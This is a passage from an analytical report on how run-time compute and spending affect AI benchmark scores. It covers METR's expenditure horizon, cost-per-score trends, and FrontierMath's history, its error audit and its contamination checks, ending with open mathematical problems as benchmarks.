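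The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the enlarged one. The last two columns compare a single run at the full budget with ten runs that split that budget and count as a success if at least one of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 63% | 65% |
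| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% | 78% |

Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain on TerminalBench is close to the gain on FrontierMath. It looks small only because the TerminalBench budget grew by about a third. Longer runs barely raise HealthBench scores, but many separate tries raise them a lot.

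The FrontierMath result is shaky because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied a great deal between models. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. Still, when models received feedback on whether their answers were right, about 65% of FrontierMath runs succeeded, 30% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 5% ran out of tokens. Most failed runs therefore ended with tokens left.

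Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long run than with ten short ones. They solved harder problems, and solved them more reliably, but they didn't use significantly fewer tokens per problem solved.

A token limit can therefore distort a trend as well as a single score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes the apparent rate of progress among frontier models. In a post that METR quotes, AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

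There is less evidence about teams of agents. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results. One agent plans the experiments, a second writes and runs the code, two monitors review the messages between them, and another answers questions about progress. To check whether this division hurt performance, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It reached 0.80 times a human expert's efficiency, against 0.84 for the team, so the extra agents almost doubled the cost, from $101 to $190 per run, without a measurable gain. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work to separate judgement from coding skill, so a team built for performance might do better.

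### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimated how quickly the cost of a given level of performance falls. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. They then measured how this cost changed at a given score, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

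The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on a mock AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The SWE-bench figure comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes a rise in price.

These rates are well below Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 9 to 900 times a year, which was based on the price per token. Recent models write many more tokens per answer, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. Gundlach and colleagues also covered more models and left out the first months after GPT-4, when prices may have dropped unusually fast.

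To find how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices near cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year, and after removing that effect, better algorithms cut the price by a factor of roughly three a year.

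Over the same period, the cost of achieving the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the cost of a given ability falls to a tenth but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much compute, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured progress with the cost of running the test held constant. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer grew about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold at constant cost. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending per question. That share was about 15% on the AIME and 20% on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved those two scores without directly raising the cost of each answer.

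The estimate of half is an association, and it depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues used only the seven models that had set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference. On the AIME, the same check with five models implied that higher spending lowered scores. With so few models, and with newer ones tending to cost more, a regression can't separate the effect of cost from that of release date.

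More recent debate has turned to what rising costs per task mean. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that models are also taking on larger tasks. Suppose a model did one-hour jobs for $10 last year and does ten-hour jobs for $100 this year. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still the same fraction of what a person would be paid for the work. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending at run time. Testing this requires measuring human and AI spending on the same scale.

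### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed such a measure in July 2026, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement on a task. It suits optimisation problems such as making a program run faster, where the score can always get a little better.

The method has three steps, and an invented case shows how they fit together.

1. Estimate the human curve, meaning how much improvement each dollar of human labour buys from the current starting point. Suppose people charge $2,500 for every 1% of speed.
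2. Run the agent from the same starting point and record its best verified result against everything it has spent, including tokens and the chips for its experiments. Suppose it gains 1.2% for its first $1,000 and nothing afterwards.
3. Find where the curves cross. A person needs $3,000 to gain 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000.

Below $3,000 the agent achieves more than a person with the same money, and above that the person achieves more. The best plan is to spend $1,000 on the agent, which buys work that would have cost $3,000 if people did it, and spend the rest of the budget on people. METR calls the $2,000 difference the cost saving. It considers this a closer measure of the agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

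The curves cross because returns to spending on agents diminish faster than returns to spending on people. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement. If they have already found most of these, further runs find few new ones.

#### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

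For the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and brought improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records it could check. Together, the two methods suggested about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% seemed to stay level while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, so human returns were roughly linear when measured in percentage improvements.

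Six models then worked alone from a record set in March 2026. METR let each run spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Each agent had 32 chips for experiments, which accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Because training times vary from run to run, METR reran every solution that seemed to make progress more than 40 times.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Newer models kept gaining with each doubling of spending into the thousands of dollars, so their returns were roughly logarithmic. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At $10,000, Opus 4.8's speedup cost about $6,700 for each 1%, far more than a person would have charged.

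The human estimate strongly affects the result, as METR showed by recalculating the horizons with two other human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR probably underestimated that cost, because it left out much of the contributors' background thinking and the published research they drew on. One contributor estimated such background work at about 500 hours over the year.

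The horizon also measures only the speed of an improvement, not other aspects of its quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5, and rejected the rest as brittle tricks. On the other hand, METR thinks its software for running the agents wasted money on experiments, although it doubts a cheaper version would change the horizons dramatically.

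The method doesn't suit problems where progress comes in rare breakthroughs, as it often does in mathematics, because neither curve is then smooth enough to estimate reliably. Earlier work by agents also uses up the improvements they find easily, so the same model would get a shorter horizon from a later starting point. The test covers only agents working alone, although a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

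#### If the curves stop crossing

An agent could eventually match or beat people at every budget. The curves would then never cross, so the expenditure horizon would have no finite value. METR says that if this held across all of AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. On a single problem, it would mean only that people were no longer more cost-effective than the agent. Analysts could still report the agent's cost for each 1% gain, its elasticity, or the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score.

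Some tasks may already be near this point. On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts, gave each one 40 hours of chip time and a coding agent, and kept the best attempt on each of eight tasks. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the chip time (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per run, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert.

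TasteVal's tasks have fast, clear scoring, which favours agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The comparison is unfair to the model because the human experts had the scoring rule, but real research often lacks one.

### How capability changes the return

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the return to run-time spending directly. They ran Opus 5.0 on six tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, plus a fourth version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle waiting for an experiment to finish. The multiplier rose at every step. The fourth version cost 53% more in total than maximum effort and used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently.

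That implies an exponent of about 0.76, which would mean sublinear returns. However, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so returns could be superlinear, or the extra thinking could have had no benefit. Using a better model, Opus 5.5, gave about the same performance as the fourth version, which cost 42% more to run.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied how a model's abilities affect what it gains from working longer. They followed ten models on 71 tasks from two benchmarks of long research and engineering projects, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks fall into ten categories, including formal mathematics, system optimisation and software engineering. At fixed points in each run they recorded the best verified score so far. They fitted this curve to each category's average:

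score ÷ (1 − score) = A × (t ÷ t₀)^κ

Here t is the time used, as a stand-in for compute, t₀ is the time of the first measurement, and A is the odds corresponding to the score at t₀. Doubling the time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. Suppose two models both score 30% at t₀, one with κ at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. With eight times as much time, the first scores 39% and the second 55%.

Zheng and colleagues predicted A and κ from each model's results on 29 other benchmarks, weighting the benchmarks differently for each. A model's starting score and its later growth depend on different abilities, so a test with a small budget can rank models wrongly for long projects. In formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores and then drew apart. In software engineering, tests of coding and tool use tracked the final score best, while tests of scientific reasoning tracked whether a model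 was still improving late in the run. Those last comparisons rest on five models, so they are only suggestive.

Curves fitted to the early part of the runs predicted later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points, a modest improvement on the 3.1-point error from assuming no further progress.

Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 as time grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which is 4 to 5 points per doubling. But the share of models that improved on a given task fell from an average of 83% over the first interval to 48% over the last. The average score can therefore rise smoothly even when about half of the runs don't improve.

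Choosing which runs to continue raises the return. Zheng and colleagues wrote a rule that forecasts the gain from continuing a run and stops the run when the gain isn't worth the price. The forecast uses the run's progress so far and other models' completed runs. In replays of past runs, the rule saved 33% of the time on AutoLab and lost 2.4% of the score. On EdgeBench it saved 31% of the time and lost 3.3% of the score. Stopping every AutoLab run after 70% of its time would have lost about 10% of the score.

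### Reporting a score with its cost

A score alone can't show the return on spending, because it leaves out the cost. Suppose an old model scores 60% at $1 per task and a new one scores 70% at $10. The 10-point gain could come from higher spending, a better model, or both. If the new model also scores 60% at $1, the whole gain may come from higher spending. If it scores 69% at $1, nearly all of the gain comes from a better model, and the other $9 per task added only one point.

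McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores over a wide range of budgets, and compare old and new models over the same range. They also recommend stating how many answers a model could submit, whether it received feedback on which were correct, and how its budget was divided between long and short runs.

METR adds that the cost should include everything the work required, such as computing for experiments. Ideally, an evaluator would tell both agents and people their budget in advance, since someone with a week will plan differently from someone with a day. A week-long agent's score after its first day may therefore understate what it could do if it knew it had only a day. A human curve on the same tasks, measured in the same currency, then shows whether the extra spending is worthwhile compared with hiring someone.

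After one of its models disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of run-time compute. It published the results in May. A comparable curve for humans is harder to produce because mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 80 years without settling it, so nobody knows what a human solution would have cost.

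## How fast have mathematics benchmark scores risen, and at what cost?

In 2021 an OpenAI model did slightly worse than schoolchildren on arithmetic word problems. In September 2026 another OpenAI model answered every question correctly on a test of research-level mathematics. No single test covers that range. Each test stopped being useful once the best models answered almost every question correctly, and researchers then wrote a harder one.

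### From word problems to the Olympiad

In the 2021 comparison, children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and the model scored 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023 the same test was easy for OpenAI's best model.

Scores on high-school contests rose next. In mid-2023 OpenAI's best model solved 23% of the hardest problems in a contest collection, and by the end of 2024 its successor solved 95%. Models later got a perfect score on the AIME, the contest in OpenAI's o1 chart. Nine of 8,586 students got a perfect score the year Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, took it at school.

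The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder still. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician recalls that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold.

| Test | Level | Early top score | Later top score | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Middle school | 55% (2021) | Over 90% (by November 2024) | 2023 |
| Hardest contest problems | Strong high-school students | 23% (mid-2023) | 95% (end of 2024) | End of 2024 |
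| Olympiad | Best high-school students | 28 of 42 (2024) | 35 of 42 (2025) | Seven points short in 2025 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Undergraduate to graduate | Under 2% (November 2024) | 87% (June 2026) | Nearly, by mid-2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Research | 13% (October 2025) | 100% (September 2026) | September 2026 |

The tests became much harder but did not last longer. Models took about two years to master the word problems, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath lasted about sixteen months, counting from the meeting where mathematicians began writing it.

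### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when leading models already scored above 90% on the older tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped create its new, unpublished problems, which other experts then reviewed (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). The finished collection had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the lower tiers range from undergraduate questions to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level.

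For Tier 4, Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, each problem had to be one that a professional mathematician would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Experts can need weeks to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI thought some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades", as quoted in Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

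A computer grades the answers. Each problem has one exact answer, often a very large whole number, and the model submits a short Python program that returns it. Only a correct answer earns a point, so a model needs no proof and gets no credit for a good argument with a slip at the end. The model can run code while it works and use up to a million tokens per problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems as samples and scores models on the rest.

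Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark, commissioning the 300 main problems and owning them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who contributed hadn't known about the arrangement. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems.

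By March 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI withheld the remaining solutions and Tier 4 problems.

### Scores up to April 2026

Epoch AI tested six leading models at launch, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The organisers expected models to stay below 5% for years, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. The table shows how scores rose on the original version of the test.

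| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 10% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| Winter 2025–26 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 40% |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

A record score comes from one model's run, so it doesn't show how many problems at least one model could solve. Greg Burnham estimated that number in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). He made 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 and counted the problems it solved at least once. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run, 35% in two, and 46% in all 32. The second run added 5.4 points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Burnham also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each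 of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

Including every other run that Epoch AI had on file, from several companies' models, raised the total solved to 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only one with a web search tool, which solved 14 problems that no other model had. Burnham estimated that all these models together would solve fewer than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited repeated runs.

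This count can distinguish better reliability from new ability. A new model that gains by solving problems earlier models had solved only occasionally has become more reliable. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems, four of which no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, but only one of them was new, so most of its gain was in reliability.

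### The 2026 audit

Much of what seemed out of reach in October 2025 was probably impossible, because many problems had errors. At launch, Epoch AI had found errors in about one problem in 20 in a second review of a random sample. Burnham's October article cited an estimated error rate of 7% and allowed for 10% to be safe. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI found errors in 42% and released a second version on 12 June.

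Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. That left 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' rankings stayed similar but all scores rose. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The audit left 172 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, or 57%, the same as Burnham's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that by October 2025 models had solved, at least once, a large majority of the problems that had a correct answer on file. A model can almost never match a wrong answer with dozens of digits, so repeated attempts at a faulty problem almost never succeed. This helps explain why the gains from repetition shrank so quickly.

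Benchmark errors also lower strong models' scores more than weak models', because a weak model would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway. The errors therefore made progress look slower as scores approached the maximum.

The jump from 52% in April to 87% in June therefore combines a corrected test with a better model. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on both versions of Tier 4, which allows a rough estimate of each effect there. The model scored 13% on the original and 19.5% on the corrected version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which compiles Epoch AI's data. If GPT-5.5 Pro's 40% had risen in the same proportion, it would have scored about 62%, and the correction would account for a little under half of the 48-point rise to Fable 5's score. This estimate is crude because GPT-5 Pro solved only six problems on one version and eight on the other.

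On Tiers 1–3, the correction may account for most of the rise. If no model could have got credit on a faulty problem, GPT-5.5's 52% would have become about 90% on the corrected test. That estimate is too high, since Fable 5 led in June with 87%, probably because models had given the expected answer to some of the faulty problems. Even so, the calculation makes a large difference between the two models unlikely.

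### Today's scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated. At the end of that month, GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78%. The test still separates weaker models, such as Grok 4.7, which scored 17%. Each of Tier 4's 41 private problems is worth 2.4 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

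GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in September on the Math-ECI, the mathematics version of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

### Points per doubling of spending

OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold, or 1.6 doublings, a year. The table shows how much OpenAI's models gained on three tests per doubling of that spending, assuming the same growth rate held in 2023.

| Test | Period | Scores | Doublings of OpenAI's compute spending | Points per doubling |
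|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest contest problems | Mid-2023 to end of 2024 | 23% to 95% | 2.4 | 30 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | November 2024 to April 2026 | 2% to 52% | 2.3 | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | October 2025 to September 2026 | 19.5% to 100% | 1.6 | 50 |

If spending had grown fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, each figure in the last column would be about a fifth lower.

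No company publishes what it spends on mathematics, so none of these figures measures the return on mathematics funding. If mathematics took a growing share of OpenAI's budget, the true return per doubling was lower than the table shows.

The Tier 4 figure is also high partly because the scores passed through the steep middle of the S-curve. They ended at the maximum, so the next doubling of spending cannot raise them.

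### The same scores in log-odds

A standard remedy is to convert percentages to log-odds, which stretch out the scale near 0% and 100%:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the share of problems solved. A score of 50% gives a log-odds of 0, and equal steps on the log-odds scale multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
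| Tiers 1–3, original | November 2024 | Best of six models | 2% | −3.9 |
| | April 2025 | o3 | 10% | −2.2 |
| | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | −1.1 |
| | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 0.1 |
| Tier 4, corrected | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 19.5% | −1.4 |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 2.0 |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

Percentage points make progress look slow when scores are near zero. The rise from 2% to 10% was 8 points, while the later rise from 25% to 52% was 27 points. In log-odds, the earlier rise was larger, at 1.7 compared with 1.2.

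The opposite happens near the top of the scale. On Tier 4, the record rose by 68 points in the eight months to June 2026 and by 10 points in the next three, so monthly progress fell from about 8.5 points to 3.3. In log-odds, monthly progress rose from about 0.42 to 0.57, so the slowdown in percentage points comes entirely from the 100% ceiling.

Log-odds are unreliable near the top of a benchmark's range. GPT-6 Astra missed one question of 41, which gives log-odds of 3.7; a second miss would have lowered that to 3.0. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score has no finite log-odds. On the original version, the faulty problems kept the real maximum well below 100%, so the conversion understates the gains of the strongest models.

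Even so, increased spending alone can't explain the change on Tier 4. OpenAI's odds of a correct answer grew about 165-fold between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, while its compute spending grew a little less than threefold. In the o1 chart, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in training compute only about quadrupled the odds. Either later methods got far more from each dollar, or OpenAI directed much more of its spending at problems of this kind, or, more likely, both. Which mattered more can't be determined from the scores.

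### What it costs to produce a score

Running the test is cheap compared with building the models. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a problem would cost $50 if a model used its full limit of a million tokens and all of them were output. At that price, the 41 private problems in Tier 4 would cost at most about $2,050 and the 285 in Tiers 1–3 about $14,000, provided that the limit and the bill count tokens the same way. Most attempts should cost less, because input tokens are cheaper and models often stop early. At METR's rate of $150 an hour for skilled engineers, $50 buys 20 minutes of an expert's time.

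How much extra reasoning improves the score varies widely from one model and test to another.

- GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a million. It had hit the lower limit on only 3% of the problems. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to high, at the lower limit, added 2 points.
- On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 scored 27% and GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that uses more compute, scored 38%. Epoch AI also ran GPT-5.4 ten times and found that it solved 38% at least once. The cheaper model could match the expensive one only if someone picked the correct answers out of its ten attempts.
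- GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 4 points on Tier 4 but by less than 1 point on Tiers 1–3.
- Google DeepMind's co-mathematician, a team of agents built largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48% on Tier 4, while the base model alone scored 19%. The team had no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem.

The co-mathematician's gain of 29 points is by far the largest, but compute doesn't account for all of it. The system could also search the literature, develop longer programs, and have some agents review the work of others. DeepMind credits these features for the improvement and notes that the system probably cost more to run than earlier entrants. Separating the effect of the tools from that of any extra spending would require testing a version with the same tools and a smaller budget.

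Two scores for the same model can also differ because of compute. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11%, as a commenter complained in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI also measured about 10% for o3, well below OpenAI's highest figure. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more run-time compute or a different subset of problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. A chart that mixed company figures with Epoch AI's would therefore show rises and falls that were not caused by differences between models.

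Extra compute stops helping once a test is saturated. GPT-6 Astra got its best Tier 4 score at medium effort. OpenAI's published table gives each model's highest score across all effort levels, which slightly favours models with more settings, because the best score from several runs on 41 problems is partly due to luck.

### Could the scores be misleading?

The most obvious worry is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test's questions or answers in training. The suspicion is fair because OpenAI has access to some of the solutions, but Epoch AI can check for contamination because it has kept others private. A model that had memorised solutions should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the rest.

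| Model and test | Problems whose solutions OpenAI holds | Problems whose solutions only Epoch AI holds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tier 4, the difference is the opposite of what contamination would produce. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction contamination would produce, but Epoch AI held back only 53 solutions there, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. This check could miss contamination on Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI had the statements of all those problems and could have had someone solve them.

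Results from OpenAI's rivals are better evidence. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83%. Contamination could have added a few points to some OpenAI scores, but it can't explain the overall rise.

Training aimed at the test is harder to rule out. A developer can commission thousands of problems in the same style, with long numerical answers that a program can check, and train a model without ever using a FrontierMath question. The commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suspected OpenAI of tuning its models towards the test, at least indirectly, but gave no direct evidence in that comment. Such training would produce real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the scores suggest.

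Lucky guesses hardly affect the scores. The problem writers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics, and one public problem, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer of about seventy digits. In Burnham's extra runs, GPT-5 made 1,000 further attempts at ten unsolved problems and never got one right. If each attempt had had a 1% chance of success by luck, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 23,000.

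Shortcuts are a bigger concern, because a model can reach the right number without the understanding the problem was meant to test. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, judged the models' solutions to two of his problems valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem after finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let the model skip much of the work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues more generally that high scores on mathematics tests can come from memory, pattern matching and heuristics as well as from sound reasoning.

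*Calabi-Yau at 50* overstates what the Tier 4 scores show when it concludes that AI can now solve a well-defined, generic research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knew and that fits in a few lines of code, whereas much of research consists of proving statements that may turn out to be false.

Models score lower on tests that require proofs, though these tests have very few problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems right in the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in the same month. Experts have to read every First Proof answer, which is slow and expensive, so each round has only ten problems, each worth 10 percentage points.

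Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that anyone writing a new reasoning test must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and questions that human experts answer better than AI. First Proof is hard to grade. Tests made of unsolved problems lack questions that experts answer better than AI, since nobody has an answer to compare with the model's.

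## What do solved open problems show about returns?

An open problem is a question that no mathematician has answered. By September 2026 models had reached the maximum score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and researchers were already turning to open problems as the next test. Open problems have no answer key that could leak into a model's training data. They also have no ceiling, because researchers can add more when a fixed list runs out. Unlike most capability scores, a count of solved problems has a true zero.

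A count of solved problems has the drawback of giving every problem the same weight, though some may be questions that a few specialists wrote down and forgot and others may have remained unsolved after a century of work. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the problems Paul Erdős posed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved as obscure, with solutions that slightly modified well-known techniques. They put three others in a different class, including the unit distance conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May, because each was famous in its field.

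Nobody knows an open problem's difficulty in advance. A model that solves 3% of a list may be weak, or most of the list may be nearly impossible. Models also tend to solve the easy problems first, so returns on a fixed list can appear to diminish partly because only the hard ones are left.

### Epoch AI's two sets of open problems

Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026. The solution to each problem is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program called a verifier tests proposed solutions to each problem. Models get a million output tokens per attempt, plus web search and a Python tool, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

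The set had grown to 50 problems by the end of July, and Epoch AI sorts them into tiers of significance with the help of mathematicians. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal, but Epoch AI later removed the problem from the set because it wasn't notable enough.

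Deciding who solved a problem has been just as awkward. On 11 August Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, because the team had used AI and couldn't separate its own reasoning from the AI's. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Anthropic's Claude had found together. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions that probably depended on AI but that AI didn't reach alone. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. Counting them this way could raise the number of AI solutions even if no more problems were solved.

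Adamczewski and Bloom point out two further limits of this format. Most open problems need a proof of a general statement, which a verifier of this kind can't check. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution in the required form, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, avoids both limits by requiring proofs. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open on his website. He included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program checks that the model proved exactly the right statement without adding assumptions.

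Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It works without internet access but has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

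By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

### Counts from older lists

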